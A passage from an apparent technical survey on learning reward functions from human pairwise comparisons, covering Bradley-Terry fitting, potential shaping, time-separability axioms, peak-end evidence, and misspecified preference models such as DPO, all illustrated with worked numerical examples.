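Sampling error in *p* is smaller near 1, which offsets part of this effect. Even so, a learner needs about 400 comparisons to measure a return difference of 0 with a standard error of 0.1, about 2,200 for a difference of 3, and about 41,000 for a difference of 6. For the difference of 6, it can instead compare each trajectory with a third whose return lies halfway between them. Measuring these two differences of 3 and adding them takes about 8,900 comparisons in total for the same standard error.

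The multiplier also applies to errors from other sources, such as a neural network that fits the data slightly wrongly. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three options, *i*, *j* and *k*. In the data, people prefer *i* to *k* with probability 0.99 and *k* to *j* with probability 0.02, which implies a probability of 0.67 for *i* over *j*. Suppose two trained models both learn the 0.02 correctly, but one learns 0.9999 for *i* over *k* and the other learns 0.9801. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, the models then predict 0.995 and 0.50 for *i* over *j*. (Their paper prints 0.96 for the first prediction, which appears to be a slip.) A difference of about two percentage points on a pair in the data has become a difference of almost 50 points on a new pair.

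### Fitting returns by cross-entropy

Real data contain individual choices, and many pairs appear only once, so learners rarely invert each pair separately. They look for the returns that make all *N* recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy

L(G) = −(1/N) Σ log logistic(β(G(chosen) − G(rejected)))

where the sum runs over the recorded comparisons. This is a form of logistic regression, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes. Each comparison is a row of data with +1 for one trajectory, −1 for the other and 0 for all the rest, and the returns are the coefficients.

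Bewley and colleagues use this method as the first stage in learning a reward for flying simulated aircraft. They fit one number to each trajectory by gradient descent, ignoring what happens within the trajectory, and then split each number into rewards for single steps. Christiano and colleagues do both at once by replacing *G* in the loss with a sum of rewards from a neural network.

The loss has its minimum in the right place because of how it treats a single pair. Suppose the person prefers the first option with probability *p* and the model predicts *q*. With unlimited data, the average loss for this pair is

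−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and its derivative with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). The derivative is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the loss is lowest at *q* = *p*. For Person 2's choices between AB and AA, the losses at several inferred differences are as follows.

| Inferred difference in return | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
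| Predicted probability *q* | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| Average loss | 0.361 | 0.222 | 0.191 | 0.208 | 0.244 |

The loss is lowest at the true difference of 3. It is only 0.017 higher at 4, which is another sign that the size of a strong preference is hard to measure.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this to many pairs. They show that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. This divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. Each pair's weight depends on how often it appears in the data.

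If the softmax model is right, the true returns make the divergence zero for every pair. Zero is the lowest possible divergence, so any best fit must match the true choice probabilities for every pair in the data. If those pairs connect all the trajectories, these probabilities determine *G* up to a constant. If the model is wrong, the best fit may trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others, so it can change when the learner collects the same pairs in different proportions.

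The guarantee applies at the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. With one free parameter per trajectory, the loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The loss is not generally convex for a neural network, which also may not be flexible enough to represent the true returns.

### Different rewards with the same returns

Even perfect knowledge of *G* leaves some doubt about *R*. Person 1 has rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, and returns of 0, 1, 1, 2. Rewards of 5 and 6 would give returns of 10, 11, 11, 12, which differ from Person 1's by a constant, so both sets of rewards predict the same choices. This ambiguity is harmless as long as every trajectory has two steps. If some trajectories were longer, adding 5 to the reward at every step would favour the longer ones, and choices between long and short trajectories would distinguish the two sets of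 rewards.

There is more room for doubt when the reward can depend on the move from one state to the next. Skalse and colleagues study this case, with trajectories that never end and a discount factor below 1. They prove that comparisons of whole trajectories determine *R* except for two kinds of change. One is any change to the reward for moves that can never occur. The other is a form of potential shaping, which replaces *R* with

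R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is a function that assigns a number to each state.

For example, suppose every trajectory starts in A, the discount factor is 0.9, and the person gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in B. A potential of 0 for A and 10 for B turns this into a very different reward function.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
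|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |

The original reward is like an income of 1 a day for living in B. The shaped reward is like a single payment of 9 on moving in, which the person must hand back on moving out. Both give the same return for every trajectory that starts in A:

- Staying in A forever has a return of 0 under both.
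- Moving to B at once and staying there has an original return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9. The shaped return is the single payment of 9.
- Moving to B and straight back to A, then staying there, has an original return of 0.9. The shaped return is 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9.

This works because the added terms cancel along the way. Each step adds γΦ for the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount, after discounting, for the state it leaves. Over the first *n* steps of a trajectory, only the two ends remain:

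G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The term for the last state approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer, which leaves −Φ(s₀). If every possible starting state has the same potential, −Φ(s₀) is the same for every trajectory and cancels in every comparison. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that if two reward functions give returns that differ by a constant on all possible trajectories, the reward functions differ only by potential shaping, except on moves that never occur.

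The best policy is therefore the same under both rewards. A policy's expected return is an average of trajectory returns, so subtracting the same constant from every trajectory's return lowers every policy's expected return by that constant and leaves the policies' order unchanged. In the example, the best policy is to move to B and stay there, with an expected return of 9 either way. An agent can also rank policies by *G* alone when no *R* produces these returns. For Person 2, it would choose AB or BA.

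If trajectories could also start in B, staying there forever would have a return of 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one, so comparing that trajectory with one that stays in A would distinguish the two rewards. But if people only compared trajectories with the same starting state, the comparisons would form two unconnected groups, and the rewards would again be indistinguishable. This ambiguity still wouldn't affect the best policy, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

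Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of segments remove the ambiguity if they cover segments of every length, including empty ones, because people's choices then determine the reward of every possible move. With β = 1, a person with the original reward would be indifferent between the single move from A to B and an empty segment, while a person with the shaped reward would nearly always choose the move. The result assumes that people judge a segment only by the reward inside it. Comparisons of equal-length clips, such as those Christiano and colleagues used, leave at least a constant undetermined, because without discounting, adding the same amount to the reward of every step raises both totals equally.

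Demonstrations generally leave more uncertainty about returns than comparisons do. Choices to accept or decline the earlier coin-toss bet revealed only its average return of −1, while comparisons of finished trajectories reveal the return of each outcome. With β = 1, the person prefers winning to declining with probability 0.982 and losing to declining with probability 0.0025. The log-odds of these preferences are 4 and −6, which are the returns of winning and losing relative to declining.

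Potential shaping matters to anyone who reads the inferred reward as a description of what the person cares about. The shaped reward in the example suggests that the person enjoys arriving in B but gets nothing from being there. The reward for moves that never occur can also be changed freely, which is a practical problem if the world changes. If a new bridge opens, for example, earlier comparisons may not constrain the reward for crossing it. Skalse and colleagues note that if an agent can reach states very different from those available during learning, the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies will mostly determine the inferred reward in those states.

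## When a return splits into rewards per time step

Inverting the softmax gives a return for each trajectory, but reinforcement learning algorithms usually train on a reward for each step. Whether the returns are sums of such rewards depends on both the person and what information the state includes.

### The map from rewards to returns

Lang and colleagues write the discounted sum as a map Γ from a reward function *R* to its return function, G = Γ(R).

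The map is linear, meaning that doubling every reward doubles every return, and adding two reward functions adds their returns. A matrix can therefore represent the map, with a row for each trajectory and a column for each state. Without discounting, each entry is the number of times the trajectory visits the state. The matrix for the two-day world of A and B is as follows.

| Trajectory | A | B |
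|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 1 |
| BA | 1 | 1 |
| BB | 0 | 2 |

The image of Γ is the set of all return functions it can produce, and these are exactly the time-separable ones. The rows give G(AA) = 2R(A), G(BB) = 2R(B), and G(AB) = G(BA) = R(A) + R(B). Eliminating the rewards leaves a test that involves only returns:

G(AB) = G(BA) = ½(G(AA) + G(BB))

For Person 1, half of 0 + 2 is 1, which is also the return of both AB and BA, so Person 1 passes. For Person 2, half of 0 + 1 is ½, but AB and BA each have a return of 3, so Person 2 fails.

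With a discount factor below 1, AB and BA can have different returns, but a weaker condition still holds:

G(AB) + G(BA) = G(AA) + G(BB)

Each side contains one A and one B on each day, so the two sides are equal for any discount factor, even if the rewards differ from day to day. Person 2 fails this test too, with 6 on the left and 1 on the right.

An experimenter could run the weaker test on two pairs of trajectories without knowing β. Rearranged, the condition is that changing the second day from A to B makes the same difference whatever happened on the first day. If the person chooses by the softmax, they should choose AB over AA exactly as often as BB over BA. With β = 1, Person 1 chooses the trajectory ending in B 73% of the time in both pairs. Person 2 chooses AB over AA 95% of the time, but BB over BA only 12% of the time.

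### How few returns are separable

The two-day world has four returns, so each way of assigning values to them is a point in four-dimensional space. The assignments that split into rewards per time step form a plane in that space. Longer trajectories add dimensions to the space, but the separable assignments still form a plane because there are still only two rewards to choose.

| Days | Trajectories | Dimensions with one reward per state | Dimensions with one reward per state and day |
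|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 21 |

Over ten undiscounted days, a separable return can depend only on the number of visits to B, and each extra visit must add the same amount. It therefore can't represent a person who wants visits spread out, gets bored after the third, or cares most about the last day. A return function picked at random would almost never be separable. Real preferences are not random, and a sum of rewards per time step may be a good approximation for a taxi driver who mainly wants to save time, but many ordinary preferences are not separable.

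### Worlds in which every return is separable

Lang and colleagues prove that every return function is separable, meaning it splits into rewards per time step, if the trajectories can be listed so that each contains a state found in none of the earlier ones. The proof goes down the list and sets the reward of each new state so that the trajectory's rewards add up to its return.

| Ride | Return | New state | Its reward |
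|---|---|---|---|
| Home, Bridge, Office | 5 | Bridge | 5 |
| Home, River, Office | 7 | River | 7 |
| Home, River, Park | 2 | Park | 2 − 7 = −5 |

Any other three returns would work too. If a ride visits its new state more than once, or rewards are discounted, that state's reward is the amount missing from the ride's return divided by the discounted number of visits. Each correction doesn't change the returns of earlier rides because they never visit the new state.

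The condition requires at least as many states as trajectories, which is rare in worlds where the same states recur. It is also stronger than necessary. Suppose someone watches a traffic light for two steps as it cycles from green to amber to red and back. The three possible trajectories are green-amber, amber-red and red-green. Each colour appears in two of them, so no ordering satisfies the condition, yet every return is separable. For example, the reward for green is half of [G(green-amber) + G(red-green) − G(amber-red)]. In a finite world, every return is separable exactly when the rows of Γ are linearly independent, which a computer can check if the matrix is small enough.

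The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, in which the agent makes one choice and then stops. Each trajectory has a single state, so the return equals the reward. Lang and colleagues conclude from this that separability holds automatically.

This case covers a language model whose whole response gets one score. Because the response is a single option, the score can depend on it in any way. For example, a reader who wants exactly one joke in a speech might, like Person 2, value a speech with no jokes at 0, one joke at 3 and two jokes at 1. A scoring network can in principle represent these values, since a speech's score doesn't have to be the sum of scores for its sentences.

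Treating each word as a step doesn't change this, provided that the state is all the text so far. Each finished response is then its own state, so the reward can be zero until the end and equal to the full score there. The separability assumption returns if the system scores sentences, or replies in a conversation, separately and adds the results. The assumption can fail for replies because a user may want one clarifying question before the answer but be annoyed by three.

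### Axioms for additive returns

Another approach is to start from a person's preferences between whole courses of events and ask what conditions allow a sum to represent them. Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, did this for consumption plans over an infinite future. One of his conditions, which HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* calls non-complementarity, is a form of independence across time. If a person prefers one first period to another when a certain future follows, they must prefer it whatever future follows, and their preferences between futures must not depend on the first period.

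Person 2 violates this condition. If the second day is A, Person 2 prefers B on the first day, because BA is worth 3 and AA is worth 0. If the second day is B, Person 2 prefers A on the first day, because AB is worth 3 and BB is worth 1.

Koopmans also assumed stationarity, which means that putting the same first period in front of two futures doesn't change which one the person prefers. Even with both conditions, the value of a plan need not be a sum, and can be any suitable increasing function of the value of the first period and the value of the rest. The discounted sum also requires that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what comes later. In a survey of the more general form, Becker and Boyd write that additive utility came to dominate economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, while its plausibility was pushed aside.

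Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, bring chance into the problem. They start from the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for choices between lotteries:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*.
- Continuity: if *y* lies between *x* and *z*, some gamble between *x* and *z* is exactly as good as *y*.
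- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers.

A person who satisfies these axioms acts as if they gave each trajectory a number and chose the option with the highest average. These numbers define a return function, but the axioms don't restrict how it varies over time. Person 2 can satisfy all four axioms, including independence. They prefer AB to BB, and if a coin toss decides whether each is replaced with AA, the averages become 1.5 and 0.5, which keeps the same order. This independence axiom concerns events that exclude one another, since the coin lands on only one side. Koopmans's version concerns days that both happen, and watering on one day can affect the value of watering on the next.

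Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore add an axiom about time. Memorylessness requires a person's preferences between futures to depend only on the current state and not on how they got there. It leads to a formula with two numbers for each step *t*, a reward *r* and a positive multiplier *m* on everything that follows:

G(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t)G(h)

A card game shows that a player can be memoryless even when the return is not a sum of rewards per time step. Card A scores 1 point, and card D scores nothing but doubles all later points. A then D scores 1, D then A scores 2, A twice scores 2, and D twice scores 0. The two mixed orders total 3 and the two unmixed ones total 2, so the returns fail even the weaker test for separability. The player is still memoryless, because A is the better next card whatever came before.

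Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to make every multiplier 1 and so get an undiscounted sum. They admit that additivity is hard to interpret and suggest judging it by one of its consequences, which is that the person can ignore any part of a trajectory that is already fixed when choosing the best option for the rest. They warn people who use inverse reinforcement learning that a reward function alone may be inadequate unless the person being modeled satisfies this axiom.

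Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, cover both discounted and undiscounted sums with one axiom. It requires that putting the same step in front of two futures shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step:

G(t, then h) − G(t, then h′) = γ(t)(G(h) − G(h′))

They prove that a person's preferences satisfy this condition and the four lottery axioms exactly when the returns can be computed from a reward and a discount factor for each step. Time-separable returns are the special case in which the discount factor is the same at every step.

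For Person 2, let the two futures be a single day of B and a single day of A. If the first day is A, the difference on the left is G(AB) − G(AA) = 3. If the first day is B, it is G(BB) − G(BA) = −2. The bracket on the right is the same number in both cases, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 cannot change its sign, so Person 2 violates the axiom whatever a single day of A or B is worth. Bowling and colleagues find the same violation in an example from earlier work, where the goal is to take different actions in two successive states.

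Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. Their argument works well for the plant, because a full description of the present would include how wet the soil is. It works less well for the passenger who wants one look at the river, because having already seen the river changes the value of driving along it but not the streets ahead.

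The lottery axioms can also be disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that completeness excludes goals that a person cannot compare, and that independence excludes some reasonable attitudes to risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity but keeps memorylessness. The reward for each step is then a list of numbers, and later entries matter only when earlier ones tie. A person has such preferences if they would refuse any added risk of a crash, however much time it saved.

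### Evidence from remembered pain

People often don't judge a past experience by summing its moments. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known experiment, in which 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial added 30 seconds in which the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which most students found less unpleasant, but still unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

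If every second in the water has a negative reward, the long trial must have the lower return, because it is the short trial plus 30 more unpleasant seconds. The students' choices fit the peak-end rule better, which says that people judge an experience by roughly the average of its worst and last moments. The two trials had the same worst moment, but the long one had a milder end.

But the choice alone does not rule out separability. The warming water appears only in the long trial, so by Lang and colleagues' condition some reward function fits any pair of returns for the two trials. To fit the students' choice, that function would have to give the warming water a positive reward. It would then predict that people would put a dry hand into 15°C water for its own sake, which is hard to believe. The students may have valued the relief, but relief depends on the colder water that came before.

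The peak-end rule also implies duration neglect, which means that the length of an experience has little effect on how people later judge it. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, asked 154 patients to report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted from 4 minutes to over an hour. Patients' later ratings of the total pain closely followed the worst pain and the pain in the last few minutes, and were almost unrelated to the procedure's length. An undiscounted sum of the pain in each minute would make an hour fifteen times as bad as four minutes at the same constant level of pain.

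The same pattern appeared in a randomised trial of 682 patients, reported in *Memories of Colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003). For half of them, the doctor left the instrument still for a short time at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments less painful. These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 against 4.9 for the other half.

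This evidence concerns people's memories of their own pain, and only participants in the cold-water experiment chose directly between two experiences. People comparing two-second clips of a simulated robot may judge differently, since they have little to forget. The results are more relevant when someone relies on memory to rate a long conversation or an assistant's day of work.

Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a person's goal from how they pursue it. A student who chose the longer trial could regret that choice on reflection, and so have an additive goal after all. But a learner that assumes additive returns would still infer the wrong reward, because its only data is the choice.

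### Combining different time preferences

Adding two separable goals can also produce a non-separable return. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a person who either works or plays each day. Play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 because the person cares mostly about today's fun. Work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9 because its benefits come later. A plan's return is the sum of the two discounted totals.

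| Day | Value of playing | Value of working | Advantage of playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tomorrow | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| The day after | 0.125 | 0.243 | −0.118 |

With one reward for play, one reward for work and one discount factor, the advantage of playing could shrink over time but never change sign. The combined returns are therefore non-separable, even though the return for each goal is an ordinary discounted sum.

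The person's best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.20. Working from the start is worth 3.00, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. But if they recalculate tomorrow with the same numbers, playing one more day will again look best, so they will end up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00.

Pitis proves a general result about such cases. Suppose each goal, and their combination, satisfies the lottery axioms and is consistent over time, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's action match tomorrow's preferences. Suppose also that the combination ranks two plans equally whenever every goal does. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. Consistency over time requires the combination to have the same discount factor as each goal, which is impossible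 if the goals have different discount factors.

The solution is to use a non-Markovian reward, which can depend on the past as well as on the present state and action. Pitis multiplies each goal's weight by its own discount factor after every step, so after one day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the second day, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing for one more day before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the person starts working as planned.

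The result also applies to a household robot that serves two people with different degrees of patience. It does not apply if everyone discounts at the same rate. Someone could also reject the requirement of consistency over time. Pitis notes that strict consistency gives the first day's preferences control over every later day, and he proposes a compromise in which their influence fades.

### Adding memory to the state

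Separability depends on what the state records. Person 2's returns are non-separable when the states are A and B, but separable if the state also records whether B has been visited before. The rewards are then 0 for A, +3 for a first visit to B, and −2 for a second visit.

| Trajectory | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0 + 3 | 3 |
| BA | 3 + 0 | 3 |
| BB | 3 − 2 | 1 |

Splitting B into two states adds a column to the matrix of Γ and raises the dimension of its image from two to three. The only remaining test is whether AB and BA have equal returns, and Person 2 passes it.

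Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the return of the trajectory so far. These changes add up to the return of the whole trajectory, so any return function can be written as a sum of rewards if the state contains the full history. Lang and colleagues' condition leads to the same conclusion, because each complete history is a state that no other trajectory reaches. Saying that a person's returns are separable is therefore uninformative unless we also specify the states.

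Keeping the full history takes a lot of memory. In the two-state world with ten steps, there are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible histories, and Pitis notes that the number grows exponentially with the length of the history. If every history has a separate reward, the learner also learns little about one trajectory from comparisons of another, so it loses the main advantage of adding rewards. The agent needs the same memory when it acts, since the best action on the second day depends on the first day.

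A small amount of memory is often enough. For Person 2, one yes-or-no record is enough. The peak-end rule requires the worst discomfort so far and the latest discomfort. Pitis's method requires one number per goal. If the discount factors are constant, a clock can replace those numbers, because the weights then depend only on the time.

However, someone has to know which facts to record. A clock doesn't help Person 2, who fails the test even with a different reward for each day. Remembering only the previous day works in the two-day world but can fail in a longer one. Suppose the plant needs water once in three days, so that AAB and BAA are each worth 3 and AAA is worth 0. If rewards depend only on the present day and the one before, changing the last day from A to B adds the same amount to BAA as to AAA, because the second day is A in both. It adds 3 to AAA, so BAB would be worth 6, even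 though the plant didn't need the second watering. Recording every event that might matter avoids such mistakes but soon becomes impractical, since twenty yes-or-no records have over a million combinations.

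## Fitting per-step rewards to a person whose judgement is not a sum

A learner that models a person's returns as a sum of per-step rewards will still produce a reward function when those returns are not a sum. With unlimited data, it converges to the best-fitting reward function, but for some people the trajectory that maximizes this function is a bad one.

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) shows that even when no parameter setting is true, the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may be wrong about the quantity of interest. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) identify the limit as the member of the model class with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For choice data, this is the member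 with the lowest cross-entropy.

White also showed that the standard statistical tests are invalid in this situation. The Stanford notes give a corrected variance formula, the sandwich estimator, which accounts for sampling error but not for the bias of the best fit.

### The best fit for Person 2

Person 2 values AA at 0, AB and BA at 3, and BB at 1. Suppose the learner is given β = 1, sets the reward for A to 0, and fits a reward *x* for each visit to B. It then assigns the four trajectories returns of 0, *x*, *x* and 2*x*.

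If all six pairs appear equally often, the learner minimises the average of six losses. The derivative of each loss with respect to *x* is the predicted probability minus the true one, times the difference in the number of visits to B. Two pairs set a single visit against none, two set a second visit against a single one, and one sets two visits against none. The pair AB and BA drops out because both have one visit. At the minimum,

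2(logistic(x) − 0.953) + 2(logistic(x) − 0.119) + 2(logistic(2x) − 0.731) = 0

and the solution is *x* = 0.31. The residual in the table is the true log-odds minus the fitted log-odds.

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability | True log-odds | Fitted log-odds | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB or BA over AA | 0.953 | 0.577 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.69 |
| AB or BA over BB | 0.881 | 0.423 | 2 | −0.31 | 2.31 |
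| BB over AA | 0.731 | 0.650 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| AB over BA | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted returns are 0, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.62, so an agent trained on them chooses BB. Person 2 values BB at only 1 and another option at 3. The fitted returns also predict choices poorly. Their average loss is 0.678, compared with 0.398 for the true returns and 0.693 for a model that gives every choice a probability of one half.

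No value of *x* would have led the agent to choose AB. The fitted return of AB is always halfway between those of AA and BB, so one of those two is at least as good. Similarly, if someone wants three visits in ten days, an agent with one reward for A and one for B will prefer either no visits or ten. Discounting doesn't change this, because whichever of A and B has the higher reward is the better choice every day.

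### How the choice of pairs changes the answer

Suppose the learner sees only comparisons of AB and BA with BB. Person 2 prefers one visit to two with log-odds of 2, so the learner infers that a visit is worth −2. The fitted returns for AA, AB, BA and BB are then 0, −2, −2 and −4, and the agent chooses AA, which Person 2 considers the worst of the four. If the learner instead sees only comparisons of AB and BA with AA, it infers that a visit is worth +3, and the agent chooses BB.

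A mixture of the two kinds of comparison gives a value in between.

| Share of comparisons with BB (the rest are with AA) | Inferred value of a visit to B | Agent's choice | Its return for Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | BB | 1 |
| 25% | 1.07 | BB | 1 |
| 50% | 0.14 | BB | 1 |
| 75% | −0.72 | AA | 0 |
| 100% | −2.00 | AA | 0 |

The sign changes when the share is about 54%. Person 2 is the same in every row and answers every question using the same softmax. For Person 1, whose returns are a sum, the learner would infer a value of 1 in every row.

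The same effect occurs in ordinary regression. A straight line fitted to the curve y = x² has a slope of 1 when the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 when they lie evenly between 1 and 2. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) argue in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that such a slope depends on where the data were collected as well as on the relationship itself. Similarly, the fitted value of a visit to B averages a first visit worth +3 and a second worth −2, with weights that depend on the questions.

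In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, the clips come from the agent's own behaviour, so the inferred reward affects which pairs people see next. Suppose each round compares the agent's current favourite with AB. If the favourite is BB, the learner infers a value of −2 and the favourite becomes AA. If the learner keeps only the latest comparisons, it infers +3 in the next round and the favourite becomes BB again. If it keeps all the comparisons, the share with BB settles near 54% and the inferred value settles near 0. The agent doesn't learn to prefer AB in either case.

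Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, found a similar problem in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's probabilities imply a reward for each response, and a model with limited parameters can express only some combinations of rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO yields the expressible combination closest to the true rewards, weighting each pair of responses by how often it was compared.

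Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a reward model that can only assign them rewards of the form α, −α and 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, α ends up near 1. The reward model then ranks the second response last, although it is the best, and training lowers the average true reward below that of the untrained model. If nearly all the comparisons were between the second and third responses, α would be near −2 and the second response would correctly rank first. The example assumes unlimited data from people who follow the softmax exactly, so neither noise nor irrationality explains the failure. The analysis also assumes that training keeps the model close to its starting point.

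Disagreement between people can have the same effect. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising one response's share of the sampled data from 2% to 4% changes which of two other responses DPO ranks higher. The ranking depends on these shares even with unlimited data and complete coverage of the responses.

A non-separable return does not always lead to a bad choice. Suppose a second watering adds half as much as the first, so that the returns are 0, 1, 1 and 1.5. With all six pairs equally common, the learner infers that a visit is worth 0.74. Other mixtures of pairs give values between 0.5 and 1, so the agent always chooses BB, which is also what the person wants. Person 2 is a harder case because the second visit does harm, and a single per-visit reward cannot be positive for the first visit and negative for the second.

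### Finding the error in the residuals

If the additive model were right, the residuals in the log-odds would come only from sampling error and would shrink towards zero with more data. With 100 comparisons of a pair, the observed log-odds have a standard error of about 1/√(100*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.47 for AB over AA and 0.31 for AB over BB. Person 2's residuals of 2.69 and 2.31 are several times larger, so 100 comparisons of each pair are more than enough to reject the model.

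The residuals also help to locate the error. Both large residuals are positive and involve a trajectory with exactly one visit, so the model undervalues single visits. An investigator who noticed this would think of recording whether a visit had already taken place, as in the enlarged state that makes Person 2's returns separable.

Residuals are uninformative if the data contain too few kinds of comparison. If the learner sees only AB and BA against BB, a value of −2 reproduces the choices exactly, so every residual is zero. Yet the model predicts that Person 2 would choose AA over AB 88% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. This error shows up in the residuals only if the data include first visits as well as second ones.

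When each pair of clips appears only once, an investigator cannot calculate log-odds for a single pair, but can group the comparisons by some feature, such as the number of visits in each clip, and check the model's predictions for each group. Another check is to refit the model with more weight on some comparisons. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proposes this for regression in general, since a coefficient that changes with the weights shows that the model is wrong, although a stable coefficient does not show that the model is right. The software package *maars* (2021) plots how the coefficients of a linear regression change under reweighting, and the table of mixtures above is in effect the same test applied to Person 2.

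Large residuals can have other causes. Suppose half the annotators value each visit to B at 3, the other half value it at −1, and the learner pools their answers. Every annotator has additive returns, but the pooled log-odds are 0.45 for AB over AA, 0.45 for BB over AB, and only 0.23 for BB over AA. Unlike Person 2's log-odds, these don't add up, so no return function can produce them under the softmax. A learner should therefore first check whether one number per trajectory fits the choices. If it does and the additive model doesn't, the mistake is the assumption that the return is a sum over steps.

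### A hidden state learned from examples

Person 2's returns become a sum once the state records an earlier visit, but a designer may not know what to record. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tried to learn it from data. They assume that the person keeps a hidden state *h*, which changes as the trajectory unfolds and affects the reward for each step:

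G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The hidden state may be a fact about the world that the recorded state omits, or something about the person, such as a mood or a memory of earlier steps. The learner has to infer both *R* and the update rule δ. Early and colleagues treat this as multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which each label applies to a whole bag of items. Here the bag is a trajectory, the items are its steps, and the label is the return.

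They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a list of numbers from step to step and learns when to change it. On five simulated tasks, they compared three versions with a network that had no memory. In one task, an agent had to collect a key before a treasure zone gave any reward, but the recorded state contained only the agent's position. The table gives the mean squared errors on that task for trajectories not used in training.

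| Network | How it computes the return | Error in returns | Error in rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Adds rewards that depend only on the present step | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, one output | Predicts the return from the final memory; rewards are differences between successive predictions | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, summed rewards | Predicts a reward from the memory at each step and adds them | 0.49 | 0.002 |
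| LSTM, summed rewards with a direct input | As above, but the reward also depends directly on the present step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The network with one output predicted returns best here, but gave poor per-step rewards because training used only its predictions for complete trajectories. The last network was the best on average across all the tasks. Early and colleagues plotted its memory and found that, in the key task, it separated steps with the key from steps without it.

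Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and included the learned memory in each agent's state. Agents that received the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly, since their observations did not show whether they had the key. In the hardest task, a lunar lander had to spend 50 time steps on its pad and then take off and hover. Only agents trained with the last network reliably learned to hover, and they did better than agents with access to the true rewards and hidden state. The researchers suggest that the learned memory was easier for the agents to use.

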